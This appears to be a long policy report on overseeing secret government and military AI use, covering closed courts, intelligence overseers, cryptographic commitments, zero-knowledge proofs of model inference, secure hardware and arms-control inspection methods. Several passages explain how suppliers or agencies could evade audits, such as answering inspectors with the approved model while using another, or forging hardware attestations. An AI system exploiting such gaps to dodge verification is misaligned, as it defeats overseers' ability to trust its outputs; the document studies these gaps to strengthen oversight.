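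Criminal defendants are better off because of the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980. The defence must tell the court which classified information it expects to reveal, and the judge decides in a closed hearing what it may use. The government can offer a summary or an admission of certain facts instead, but only if this leaves the defendant with substantially the same ability to mount a defence. If the judge rejects the substitute and the government still refuses to disclose the original, the judge can dismiss charges.

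Suppose police arrested a man because secret software matched his face to a photograph. A fair substitute for the classified evidence might reveal that the software returned 14 candidates and ranked him ninth, without naming the database. He could then argue that the match was weak. The Act gives civil claimants no right to such a summary, though courts have sometimes pushed agencies to provide one. In 2014 a federal judge ruled that the procedure for challenging a place on the No Fly List was unconstitutional, and the government then began giving some listed Americans an unclassified summary of its reasons for listing them.

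Britain allows closed hearings in civil cases that involve national security. Suppose secret software flags Anna, from the earlier examples, as a security risk, and she loses her airport job. If she sues, the court could exclude her and her lawyer from part of the hearing. A security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate would read the secret evidence and argue for her. After reading it, the advocate generally can't discuss the case with Anna without the court's permission. If the evidence is a payment to a suspicious account, Anna may know it was a deposit on a flat, but the advocate can't simply ask her. In some cases, judges have required the government to give the person at least the gist of the allegations.

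Special advocates can check a secret document for contradictions, but they rarely have independent evidence of what happened. In 2025 the High Court in London found that the security service, MI5, had given false evidence to three courts. MI5 had claimed that it kept to its policy of neither confirming nor denying that a man was its agent. An MI5 officer had told a BBC journalist that the man was an agent, and the journalist's records of their conversations exposed the falsehood.

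### What overseers have published about AI

CTIVD's work comes closest to a public review of AI in intelligence agencies. *CTIVD-rapport NR 74 over Automated OSINT* (2022), available on the website of the civilian service, AIVD, reviews the Dutch services' software for automated searches of online sources. CTIVD has also announced an inquiry into how the services use AI and automated data analysis.

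In June 2026, CTIVD's *Toezichtrapport over verwerking van bulkdatasets door de AIVD en MIVD* (2026) examined the large data collections that such tools would search. Most of the people in these collections are of no interest to the services. The committee found that important safeguards were deficient and that some staff could open restricted data without authorisation. The services had also failed to recognise some collections as bulk data, so they might not have applied the special safeguards to them. The committee warned that AI could make the data more useful but also worsen the intrusion into people's privacy. Ministers accepted most of its recommendations wholly or partly, according to the Dutch government's *Aanbieding beleidsreactie CTIVD rapport nr. 84 over verwerking van bulkdatasets* (2026).

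In Britain, IPCO (2025) published two documents on public authorities' use of AI with their investigatory powers.

Much of what the public knows about AI in American military operations has come from sources other than overseers with clearance. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) lists a newspaper report that the military used Anthropic's chatbot Claude in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, and a book that traced the use of Maven in targeting back to 2019. It also cites a sworn statement from a lawsuit against xAI, in which the Pentagon's chief AI officer said that xAI's chatbot had contributed to work in Maven that sent "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours".

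That is about one target every three minutes, although many people worked at once and may have prepared some targets before the war. The Pentagon released these totals when it suited its purposes in a lawsuit, so it would be hard to argue that similar totals are too secret for Congress to publish.

### What Congress and scholars want from the Pentagon

Senators pressed for the findings on the Minab school strike and, in May and June 2026, introduced several bills on military AI. Just Security found that the bills broadly agreed on monitoring AI systems in use, reporting incidents and keeping records. Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require systems to distinguish human actions from the machine's, information an investigator needs to test a claim that a person made the decision. Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would require proof that AI systems used in applying force make no more errors than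 trained people. A House committee wants to extend the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

*Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) lists questions for defence officials about their use of AI in targeting and their protections for civilians. Just Security's article argues that the bills leave open how much time, information and independence an operator needs before human involvement becomes a real safeguard.

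The Pentagon could partly show how it used AI in targeting without identifying any target. For each campaign, it could give a congressional committee the number of AI recommendations, the typical review time, the share that reviewers rejected, and the number of targets checked against recent images. Reporting on Section 702 surveillance shows that such counts can be published, and that the committee would also have to ask which tools they leave out.

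### How cleared oversight fails

Overseers can depend on the agencies they oversee. When the Senate intelligence committee investigated the CIA's interrogation of terrorism suspects, its staff worked in a CIA building on computers that the CIA supplied. The agency's inspector general found in 2014 that CIA employees had improperly accessed the committee's files. The committee still published a summary of more than 500 pages that contradicted the agency's claims about how well the interrogations had worked, so dependence on an agency doesn't always prevent a critical report.

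Friendly working relations are a less obvious risk. CTIVD has put more effort into talking with the services early, and it helps train their new staff. This can prevent violations, but it may also lead the committee's staff to see problems as the services do.

Checking AI takes technical staff, and overseers have few. Computer Weekly's *Watching the watchers* describes a panel of six, including academics and former spies, that advises the UK Commissioner on surveillance technology. Lawyers can confirm that somebody signed every approval, but finding out whether a software update changed the recommendations takes engineers with access to both versions. CTIVD can hire outside experts for this work.

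Governments can also remove overseers. President Trump dismissed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board in January 2025, around the time he dismissed the inspectors general. That left one member, a Republican, which was too few for the board to make formal decisions. The board's 2026 report put the FBI's compliance at 98.5%, close to the Justice Department's figure, but the finding would have been more convincing from a board with members from both parties.

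Even an honest and well-staffed overseer may be unable to tell the public what it knows. In March 2013 Senator Wyden asked the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, in a public hearing whether the National Security Agency collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir," and then added "Not wittingly." Wyden knew from secret briefings that this was false. He asked Clapper's office to correct the record, but didn't reveal the programme himself. The public learned about it three months later from documents Edward Snowden leaked.

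### The case for secrecy

Officials argue that wider disclosure would help adversaries, for instance by revealing which sources a system such as Maven relies on and where it is weak. An enemy can also combine small disclosures, such as a date from one report and a location from another. Allies may stop sharing intelligence if they expect it to appear in court opinions. Secrecy may also make agencies more honest with their overseers, because it is easier to admit a mistake in private.

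These are good reasons to withhold source names, thresholds and technical weaknesses, but much weaker reasons to withhold error counts or findings that an agency broke the law. CTIVD's report on bulk data describes unlawful access inside two intelligence services and has no secret version or annex. Cotton and Warner, who lead a committee responsible for protecting intelligence, wanted the March 2026 opinion released in a form "consistent with the protection of sources and methods" (Congressional Record, 2026).

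The argument about honesty has some support, since the Justice Department reported the filter tool to the court. But the court could demand answers, and everyone expected its opinion to be published. Without that expectation, an agency could admit a mistake in private and face little pressure to fix it.

Delayed publication can solve part of the problem, because details of an operation often lose their value to an enemy within months. An overseer could publish the main finding immediately and the evidence on a fixed later date. The 180-day rule for surveillance opinions was meant to work roughly this way. If the government is reluctant to publish, someone else would need the power to do so when the deadline passes. Mathematical proofs about secret records could let outsiders check some facts sooner.

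## Cryptographic proofs about secret records

Cleared overseers have to trust that nobody altered the secret files before they arrived, and the public has to trust the overseers. Cryptography can reduce the need for that trust. An agency can publish a short code that fixes the content of a secret record, so years later anyone can check whether the record the agency produces is the original. The agency can also prove that its secret records follow a rule without revealing them.

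### Fixing a record without showing it

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code called a hash. SHA-256, one of the most common hash functions, always produces a 32-byte hash. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing even one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody has found a practical way to make two files with the same SHA-256 hash, or to recover a file from its hash except by guessing the file's contents.

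Suppose Anna's city publishes the hash of her decision record on 3 March, the day it ends her housing benefit. If the caseworker adds "payslips checked" three weeks later, the record no longer matches the hash, and Anna can show a tribunal that somebody changed it.

A plain hash does not hide a record that is easy to guess. If Anna's record contained only her case number, a score from 0 to 100, and "confirm" or "reject", there would be 202 possible versions. A neighbour who knew the case number could hash all of them in a fraction of a second, find the one that matched her record's hash, and learn her score. The same attack works on a standard military form with one blank for the name of a town.

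The solution is to add a long random value to the record before hashing it. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) uses 256 random bits, which would leave the neighbour with about 10⁷⁷ values to try for each version. The resulting hash is a cryptographic commitment, which hides the record and stops the city from swapping it for another one later. To open the commitment, the city hands over the record and the random value, and anyone can hash them and check that the result matches.

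The city could still refuse to open a commitment, or say it had lost the random value. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, point out that outsiders would know that something was wrong but not what. The city might have destroyed an embarrassing record or committed to nonsense. A court could assume that the missing record would have hurt the city's case, as US courts sometimes do when a party destroys evidence, and that gives the city a reason to look after its records.

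### One code for a million records

An agency that makes thousands of decisions a day can use a hash tree to publish a single code for all of them. The agency pairs up the commitments, hashes each pair together, and repeats this with the results until only one hash remains. This last hash, called the root, would change if any record were changed.

Suppose Anna's record is the third of eight. To check it against the published root, she needs the record and its random value, the fourth commitment, the hash of the first pair, and the hash that covers the last four records. She combines these in order and compares the result with the root. Doubling the number of records adds one hash. With 1,048,576 records (2²⁰), she needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes, or 640 bytes, which would fit in a QR code on her letter. She learns nothing from these hashes about what the other records contain.

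The agency has to publish the root somewhere that it can't edit and that shows everyone the same version. Otherwise it could give one root to Anna and another to the auditors, and both checks would succeed. Kroll and colleagues suggest a newspaper or the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. The time-stamping company Surety began printing hashes in The New York Times in 1995. Hash trees also work at a very large scale. Since 2018, Google's Chrome browser has required new website certificates, which confirm a site's identity, to appear in public logs built with hash trees.

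A dishonest city might commit to two versions of Anna's record, one in which the caseworker opened her payslips and one in which he didn't, and later reveal whichever suited it. Giving each case number exactly one place in the tree prevents this. The city might also leave a case out, but if every letter that ended a benefit had to include the 640 bytes and the random value, claimants could check on a phone that their case was in the tree. In the earlier example of 500 decisions kept in a separate spreadsheet, one claimant who checked could expose the gap. This check doesn't help with secret surveillance or air strikes, because the people affected get no letter.

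Hash trees could also make redactions easier to check. Suppose the surveillance court had committed separately to each paragraph of its March 2026 opinion and published the tree's root that day. The government could later release some paragraphs and withhold others, and readers could confirm that nobody had reworded the released ones.

### Proving that secret records follow a rule

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. Suppose the city requires every approved case to carry a reviewer's signature made after the AI output. It wants to prove that all the records under its root meet this requirement, without opening any of them.

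The signature has to be digital, meaning a code that only the holder of a private key can make and that anyone can check with the matching public key. The city publishes the root, the rule and the public keys of its authorised reviewers. It then runs a program that goes through every record and

- recomputes the commitment and checks that it leads to the published root
- reads whether the reviewer approved the AI's recommendation
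- if so, checks that the signature matches an authorised key
- checks that the signed text includes the commitment to the AI output.

The last check establishes the order of events without relying on the city's clock, because nobody can sign a commitment to an output before the output exists.

The proof shows people who don't have the records that the program ran correctly and that every check succeeded. In one common design, the city's computer writes each step of the program into a long table of numbers, in which every row must follow from earlier rows by simple arithmetic. It encodes the table so that a single false row causes errors in a large share of the encoded version, and commits to the result with a hash tree. The root of that tree then determines which entries of the encoded table the city must reveal, so the city can't choose them. If a false claim causes errors in at least half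 of the entries, the chance that 40 randomly chosen ones all look right is at most 1 in 2⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. Random numbers mixed in beforehand prevent the revealed entries from disclosing anything about the records.

In the humanities grants case, DOGE staff typed the acting chairman's name on the termination letters. Under a rule like this, they would have needed his private key to produce his digital signature. But he might have signed because he believed the decision was theirs, and the proof would still have been valid.

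### Proposals for secret government decisions

Kroll and colleagues wanted the public to be able to check "procedural regularity", meaning that an agency applies the same rule to everyone and fixes that rule before knowing whom it will affect. The agency would commit to its software in advance, and to the input and outcome of each case. A zero-knowledge proof would then show that the committed software, given the committed input, produced the committed outcome. The same method could show that a person's outcome would not have changed if their sex had been different.

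The US Diversity Visa Lottery selects about 50,000 immigrants a year. The State Department's software took its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody could repeat a draw to check it, even with the source code. A programming error made the department announce wrong results in the 2012 lottery. Some applicants suspected favouritism, and winners risked reprisals from people who took a visa as a sign of secret collaboration with the United States. The department could instead publish a cryptographic commitment to its software before the draw and calculate every random choice from one starting number. If that number combined contributions from several independent parties, none of them could control the result.

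Kim (2017) objected in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* that the causes of bias often lie in society and not in the code, so technical tools can't guarantee that a system is free of it. The humanities grants support this objection. A proof could have correctly shown that Fox gave ChatGPT the same prompt for all 1,162 grants, even though the prompt was a bad way to choose grants.

*Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (Goldwasser and Park, 2017) went further and allowed the rule itself to be secret. The agency commits to both the rule and its records, and proves that the records obey the rule. The records go on a blockchain, a public list that many computers maintain jointly, so the agency can't backdate an entry. The scheme also lets an agency delete records accountably.

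A proof that a secret record obeys a secret rule is useful if somebody trustworthy has read the rule, which might otherwise permit anything. For example, a surveillance court could approve a secret procedure and publish a commitment to it. The agency's proofs would then show the public that it was following the procedure the judge had read, and that nobody had relaxed it afterwards.

#### Sealed court orders

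US judges can secretly order technology companies to give police a customer's data, and courts often forget to unseal the orders when the secrecy period ends. Frankle and colleagues built and measured a working prototype of a system in which the judge posts a commitment to the order on a public ledger, along with the date the seal expires. The police post a commitment to their request and a zero-knowledge proof that it matches the order, for instance that both name the same email address. The company posts a commitment to the data it handed over, with a similar proof.

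The paper cites the case of a Brooklyn prosecutor, arrested in 2016, who forged judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest. If the ledger had been in use, the prosecutor would have needed a judge's commitment that matched the forged order.

The table shows the main results, which the team measured with made-up data on computers with 16 processor cores and 64 gigabytes of memory.

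| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Size of one proof | 287 bytes |
| Making one proof | A few seconds to a couple of minutes |
| Checking that a request matches a particular order | A few milliseconds |
| Checking that it matches one of 1,000 orders, without revealing which | 338 milliseconds |
| Adding up a figure held by 1,000 judges, without revealing any judge's own number | Under 20 seconds |

These proofs take little enough computing time to be practical for most consequential decisions. Checking the rule about reviewers' signatures takes more computing than matching two email addresses, but even at a minute per case, a city that ends 10,000 benefits a year would need only about a week of one computer's time.

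The prototype's proofs depend on secret random numbers that its operators must destroy after setting up the system, because anyone who kept them could prove false statements. Frankle and colleagues suggest that several institutions, such as the Supreme Court and the courts' administrative office, generate the numbers together, which keeps the system safe as long as one of them is honest. Newer designs based on hash trees don't need such secrets.

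In 2018 the team was exploring a trial with federal judges, according to MIT News' *Holding law-enforcement accountable for electronic surveillance*. Stephen Smith, the magistrate judge whose proposal for public cover sheets on sealed orders inspired the system, hoped that court administrators would embrace it. No court has publicly adopted it.

Legal scholars have since proposed similar proofs for other disputes. *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues, 2023) discusses regulators who must disclose their algorithmic tools even though disclosure makes the tools easy to evade. *Using Zero-Knowledge to Reconcile Law Enforcement Secrecy and Fair Trial Rights* (Bitan, Canetti and colleagues) considers defendants who want to challenge evidence from hidden police software. The Dutch state faced the same problem as the regulators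 with SyRI, its fraud-detection system. It might have been able to prove to the court that its secret model used only simple indicators, without revealing which ones.

### Proving which model produced an output

Agencies also claim that a particular AI system produced a particular output. Rerunning the system can test this, but the supplier or agency may keep the software and input secret. Researchers are trying to solve this problem with zero-knowledge proofs, secure hardware and reruns of samples.

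#### Proofs for language models

To prove that a model produced an answer, the supplier first commits to the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. For each answer, it then proves that these weights produced the answer from the prompt. The main obstacle has been the amount of computation, because the proof has to account for every calculation in the model. *zkComposer* (2026) reports that a system called zkGPT took 147.7 seconds to prove a response of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) that the same machine had generated in less than a tenth of a second.

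The table gives published proving times from *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), *DiFR* (2025) and Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*.

| Proof system | Model | Parameters | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProve | GPT-2 Large | 0.8 billion | 526 seconds for 16 tokens, on 32 processor threads |
| zkPyTorch | Llama-3 | 8 billion | 150 seconds per token |
| zkLLM | Llama-2 | 13 billion | 803 seconds for one pass through the model |
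| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 400 billion | 110 tokens per second, on one H100 graphics chip |

Proving times aren't strictly comparable because hardware and counting methods differ. *DiFR* repeats an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer with zkLLM would take 18 days, assuming a separate proof for every token. But one pass can cover about 2,000 tokens, so a prover that waits for the finished answer could in principle prove it in about 13 minutes. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) puts published proving times at about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token, and slowdowns at 10 to 1,000 times ordinary use.

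FlashProve is a large advance on these systems. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), published on 2 November, presents it as a way for users to check that a routing service or an attacker hasn't swapped the model. Llama 4 Maverick, an openly available model from Meta, uses only about 16 billion of its 400.7 billion parameters for each token. According to *Sable* (2026), a paper on a competing system, FlashProve's proof is about 18.8 megabytes per request and hides the weights. Anthropic's team also produced a computer-checked proof that the protocol is sound, but only tested the program that implements it.

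The overhead is still 70 to 95 times the cost of running the model, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). This is far too expensive for a chatbot with millions of users, but not for many government offices. An office that handles 1,000 recommendations a day, at 2,000 tokens each, would need one chip for about five hours a day at FlashProve's published speed. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review from September, found that none of the four suppliers it examined sold such proofs and said the method still needed research and development. FlashProve suggests that this judgment is out of date on cost, but it is a prototype, and an agency would still need its supplier's cooperation.

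FlashProve also proves a slightly different model from the one companies normally run, because it replaces the model's usual decimal arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, which is easier to prove. Song (2026) argues in *FlashProve-Next* that the two versions can diverge on long texts, so an honest supplier may be unable to prove an answer it gave.

Song's own system checks random samples of the original calculation and accepts small rounding differences. For a model with 0.6 billion parameters, making a proof took 450 seconds and checking it took about a hundredth of a second. At its default settings, the system may accept a response in which the supplier replaced almost half of the tokens. Song designed it to catch companies that save money by using a cheaper model, but an agency that wants to mislead a court may only need to change "no" to "yes". For consequential decisions, a proof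 therefore has to cover every token.

Even a valid proof doesn't rule out that an official asked several times and chose the answer they liked. To expose this, the agency would have to commit to every prompt and answer as they occur and give auditors the full count.

#### Secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area that the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or change. The chip hashes the software it has loaded, which can include a model's weights, and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in, producing an attestation. An outsider checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved system. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes using this approach to process encrypted data that is readable only on servers that can prove they are trustworthy.

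Attestation typically slows the model by some percentage rather than by dozens of times, so agencies could use it much sooner than proofs. But as Song notes, outsiders have to trust the chip maker's keys and software, and trust that the chip doesn't leak secrets through side effects such as timing or power use.

The agency may also keep the machine in its own building, and chip makers generally don't promise protection against an owner who tampers with the hardware. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which used less than $1,000 of equipment connected to a server's memory to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD processors. An attacker with such keys can forge attestations. An agency could reduce the risk by having an independent body keep the machine or seal its case. A foreign government examining an American strike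 would also have to trust an American chip company.

#### Re-running a sample

An inspector who has the weights, the prompts and the random settings can regenerate some of the answers. The results may differ slightly because different chips round numbers differently, so the inspector checks whether the difference is small enough to be rounding. Song points out that ordinary customers can't do this because they have none of these materials. Overseers with security clearance, such as the Dutch committee CTIVD, could have all three, and for them this is probably the most practical method.

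With *IMMACULATE* (2026), an auditor can reportedly detect more than 40% of individual answers that came from a different model, but possibly as few as 1.3% of those from a compressed version of the right one. At 1.3%, the auditor would need about 230 answers for a 95% chance of catching the supplier, by the same arithmetic as for audit samples. The estimated rate of false alarms is below one in 100,000 answers, a figure that comes from a statistical model because the tests covered only thousands of honest answers.

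*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a method that recomputes selected parts of the work inside secure hardware. In two tests where a company substituted a different model, the method detected the substitution 98.0% and 79.6% of the time.

The supplier must commit to its work before it learns which answers the inspector will check. Otherwise, as *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) explains, it can give users a cheaper model and use the advertised one only to answer inspectors. An agency could likewise make decisions with an unapproved system and use the approved one only for inspections. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), committing to all the intermediate results of a calculation took 5.8 milliseconds, while a full zkLLM proof for the same 7-billion-parameter model took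 388 seconds. But the faster method reveals some of the model's weights whenever an inspector checks an answer, so it is poorly suited to a classified system.

Outsiders can send a model questions and compare the statistics of its answers with those of the advertised model. In *API-TAIL* (2026), the highest false-alarm rate for any honest service ranged from 0.2% to 6.9%, depending on the group of services tested. The method doesn't work for systems such as Maven, because the public can't send them questions.

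### What no proof can supply

None of these techniques can show that a record was true when someone made it. If Anna's caseworker types "payslips checked" on 3 March without opening the payslips, the city can commit to the false note that evening and later prove that nobody altered it. Frankle and colleagues write that technology alone can't force a log to match real events.

A proof about a model has the same limit. Even if the military had been able to prove that Maven recommended the school in Minab as a target based on exactly the entry in the intelligence database, that entry would still have been years out of date.

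Proofs also can't show that nothing happened outside the system. A caseworker who consults a chatbot on his own phone leaves no trace in the city's tree, so every proof about the tree will still succeed. The sealed-orders system reduces this problem because police and companies both make records, so each can expose the other's false entry. If they collude, they can leave the ledger empty or fill it with false entries that agree. Frankle and colleagues would then rely on judges to ask for the ledger entries when police use the data in court, so perhaps no one will ask if police never use it there.

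A cryptographic proof can't show that a reviewer thought about a case. If the rule is that a caseworker must sign each recommendation, a caseworker who signs 400 in an hour satisfies it. Proving that every file stayed open for ten minutes wouldn't help, because a file can be open without anyone reading it. It would be more useful to prove that reviewers rejected at least 80% of planted errors. The overseer would have to plant the errors and commit to the list in advance, so that nobody could change it afterwards. This test would measure how well reviewers catch errors overall, but not whether anyone thought about a particular case.

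### What a root or a count can reveal

A well-made commitment hides a record's content, but the commitment's existence and timing can still reveal information. Frankle and colleagues give the example of a low-crime area where a criminal group sees that the local judge has just approved secret surveillance. The group might guess that it is the target. Judges could post their commitments under the name of a larger group of courts, so that nobody could tell which court had approved the order. Police could also prove that a request matches one of the last 1,000 orders without revealing which one.

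Counts can be just as revealing. If a military command published the number of targeting records under each day's root, an enemy might see it rise from 40 to 900 just before an offensive. Publishing totals frequently is also risky because the difference between two of them may describe a single case. The 20 hashes that open a record reveal its position in the tree, which shows roughly when it was made if the records are in chronological order. A proof can also reveal a record's length unless the agency pads all records to the same size.

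An agency can avoid most of these leaks by publishing on a fixed schedule, shuffling the records and adding dummy records so that the tree is always the same size. However, the dummy records also hide the number of decisions, which is often what people most want to know. The agency could prove a rough range instead, such as that the tree contains between 500 and 1,000 real decisions.

Even a failure to produce a proof can leak information. Song notes that if the proof system sometimes fails on honest answers, the pattern of failures depends on the model's hidden calculations, so someone who sends enough questions could learn about those calculations.

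Intelligence agencies also worry about how long a commitment will keep a record secret. A SHA-256 commitment hides a record from any foreseeable computer, but some records must stay secret for half a century. Frankle and colleagues therefore recommend a type whose contents no amount of computing power could reveal, such as the Pedersen commitment. However, a future quantum computer might let the agency pass off a false record as the one in its Pedersen commitment.

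Publishing a root for one of the most secret programmes would confirm that the programme exists. The agency could instead give the root to a court or a parliamentary committee. The overseer could then detect later changes to the records, but the public would have to trust its findings.

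## How arms inspectors check secret objects

An agency can submit its secret records to a court or a parliamentary committee, but rival states have no overseer that both trust. Even so, they have checked each other's claims about some of their most secret weapons. Between 1988 and 2020, American and Russian inspectors visited each other's missile bases and factories, where they counted and measured weapons without learning how the weapons were built.

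### Counting warheads under New START

New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, capped each side at 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. It took effect in February 2011 and expired on 5 February 2026.

Verification under New START began with declarations. The United States and Russia each had to report their deployed warheads, missiles and launchers within 45 days of the treaty taking effect, and they updated this database every six months, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The data included where each deployed missile was and how many warheads it carried. Between updates, they notified each other of changes, such as a heavy bomber leaving its home country for more than 24 hours. They exchanged 1,800 notifications in the first year,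 according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New START*.

Every missile and heavy bomber also had a unique identifier, a permanent code that its owner applied. Inspectors could read the code and look it up in a database, so a missile with an unlisted code would have been strong evidence of cheating.

Each side could make 18 short-notice inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. The treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities* sets out the procedure for these ten:

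1. The inspectors land at an agreed point of entry and name the base they want to visit within four hours.
2. Within an hour of that choice, the host stops moving missiles, launchers and any container large enough to hide one out of the base. It also may not start adding or removing warheads.
3. At the base, the inspectors choose a missile.
4. The host prepares the front of the missile for viewing. It may cover the warheads, but the inspectors must be able to see how many there are.
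5. The inspectors compare their count with the declared number for that missile.

If one missile in ten had carried extra warheads, inspectors choosing ten missiles at random each year would have had a 65% chance of finding at least one in a single year and a 96% chance over three years. Auditors use the same arithmetic when they sample benefit decisions.

If the host said that an object on the missile wasn't nuclear, it could prove this with a neutron detector. Inspectors chose the point to measure. The host's staff first measured the background radiation at least 50 metres away, then set the limit at the background count plus four times its square root. If the background was 100 counts, the limit was 100 + 4 × 10 = 140, and an object that gave 140 or fewer passed. Counts vary randomly by roughly their square root, so a harmless object would fail by chance only about once in 30,000 tests.

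Either side could have rigged the detector, so the annex gave both sides a role in checking it. The side that supplied the detectors had to let the other side examine a sample of each model beforehand and partly take apart the sets the supplier brought. The sets then stayed in sealed containers, and the inspectors chose one when they arrived. The host took any photographs with its own camera, after the inspectors agreed to the angle.

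#### How the inspections ended

Both sides paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia refused to resume them in 2022 and suspended the treaty in February 2023, citing American support for Ukraine. It promised to respect its limits but stopped sharing data. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the United States called the suspension "irresponsible and unlawful" and took countermeasures that included withholding its own data.

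Without inspections, American officials could say only that Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* also reports that Russia offered in September 2025 to keep to the limits for another year, without verification, and that Washington never formally replied.

On 19 November 2026, the presidents of the United States, Russia and China agreed to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps towards new limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

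### Monitoring a missile factory

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. A total ban is easier to check than a limit, because a single missile proves a violation. But the Soviet plant at Votkinsk, which had assembled the banned SS-20, still made the permitted SS-25, and the two missiles had very similar first stages.

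The treaty therefore let up to 30 American inspectors live at Votkinsk and monitor its gates around the clock for up to 13 years. The Soviet Union had the same right at a plant in Magna, Utah. Any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile had to stop. The inspectors could measure its load, open up to eight missile canisters a year and X-ray a section of the others. The X-ray showed enough to distinguish an SS-25 from an SS-20 but little of how the missile worked.

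The two governments had disputes over the arrangement. In March 1990 the Soviet side sent some missiles out before they had agreed on how to use the X-ray machine, so the inspectors couldn't scan them. But the monitoring continued until the 13-year term ended in 2001.

The United States later accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile starting in 2008. Russia denied it, and the treaty ended in August 2019. Inspectors at Votkinsk would probably have missed this missile even if they had stayed, because a different company made it. Continuous monitoring can give very good evidence, but only about the factory being monitored.

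### Managed access to chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, covers military sites and thousands of ordinary factories with commercial secrets to protect. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, declared or not. The accused state can't refuse, but the Convention's executive council can block the request by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours.

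The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach the country. It can then negotiate the boundary of the area they may inspect, but it must let them in within 108 hours of their arrival. During the negotiations, the inspectors monitor vehicles leaving the site. Once inside, they have up to 84 hours to inspect it.

Once inside, inspectors work under managed access, meaning agreed limits that protect unrelated secrets. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and limit chemical tests to detecting whether a banned substance is present. It can also ask the inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them. If it blocks their view of something, it must make every reasonable effort to address their concern another way, for instance by letting them measure a covered tank to show that it is too small for the suspected use.

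The Convention also lets inspected sites log off their computers as a precaution. That makes sense when inspectors are checking whether a plant makes nerve agent. An inspection of AI use would need to forbid it, since the evidence would be on the computers.

By July 2023, routine inspections under the Convention had confirmed the destruction of every chemical weapons stockpile that members had declared, more than 70,000 tonnes in all. But the inspections covered only what members had declared. In September 2017, inspectors certified that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile. Six months later, somebody used a Russian-developed nerve agent in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility.

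Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can request a challenge inspection when they suspect another member of cheating, but none did in the treaty's first 25 years, not even Britain after the Salisbury poisoning. The accuser may have to reveal its intelligence, and if the accused country has already moved the evidence, a clean result will help that country. The power to inspect anywhere may still deter some cheating, but nobody knows how it would work against a determined opponent.

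### Warheads and the rigged device

New START's inspectors didn't need to know whether a covered warhead was real. A state that wanted to cheat would have hidden warheads, since a dummy would only have used up part of its allowance. A treaty on dismantling warheads would reverse that incentive, because a state could hand over dummies for destruction and keep the real weapons. Inspectors would therefore have to authenticate each warhead (confirm that it is genuine) without learning its design.

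The usual proposal is an information barrier, equipment that measures a secret object and shows the inspector only a yes or no, typically as a green or red light. Each side has a reason to distrust it. The device usually stays with the host between inspections, so the host could add a chip that turns the light green on a radio signal. An inspector who supplied the device could make it secretly store the measurements. Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, call the host's check that the device leaks nothing *certification* and the inspector's check that it measures correctly *authentication*.

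The host won't let inspectors take the device away to dismantle after the test, because by then it may contain secret data. Instead, the host can build, say, ten supposedly identical devices, and the inspectors can pick one at random to use and take the other nine home to dismantle. If the host has rigged more than one, the inspectors will take home at least one rigged device. If it has rigged exactly one, there is a one-in-ten chance that they pick that one for the test. This assumes that the inspectors can recognise tampering, which is hard with modern chips.

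#### The Trilateral Initiative

From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) developed equipment to check plutonium from dismantled weapons. The equipment tested a short list of unclassified properties called attributes. According to Glaser and colleagues, it confirmed only that the object contained plutonium, that there was at least a minimum amount, and that the mix of plutonium types was within agreed limits.

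These tests show that an object contains weapons-grade plutonium, not that it was ever a weapon. The host also knows the minimum mass, so it can remove any plutonium above that amount and still pass. The three parties demonstrated working prototypes but never put the system into regular use.

The alternative is template matching, in which the device compares an object's full measurement with that of a known warhead. This is much harder to cheat, but the measurement is more detailed and therefore more secret.

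#### The UK–Norway exercises

Britain and Norway began working on the problem in 2007. A state without nuclear weapons must not learn how to make them, so Norwegian inspectors could not simply look inside a British warhead. In a 2009 exercise, the countries swapped roles, with Norway playing a nuclear state dismantling a weapon and British officials playing the inspectors. The mock weapon contained radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium.

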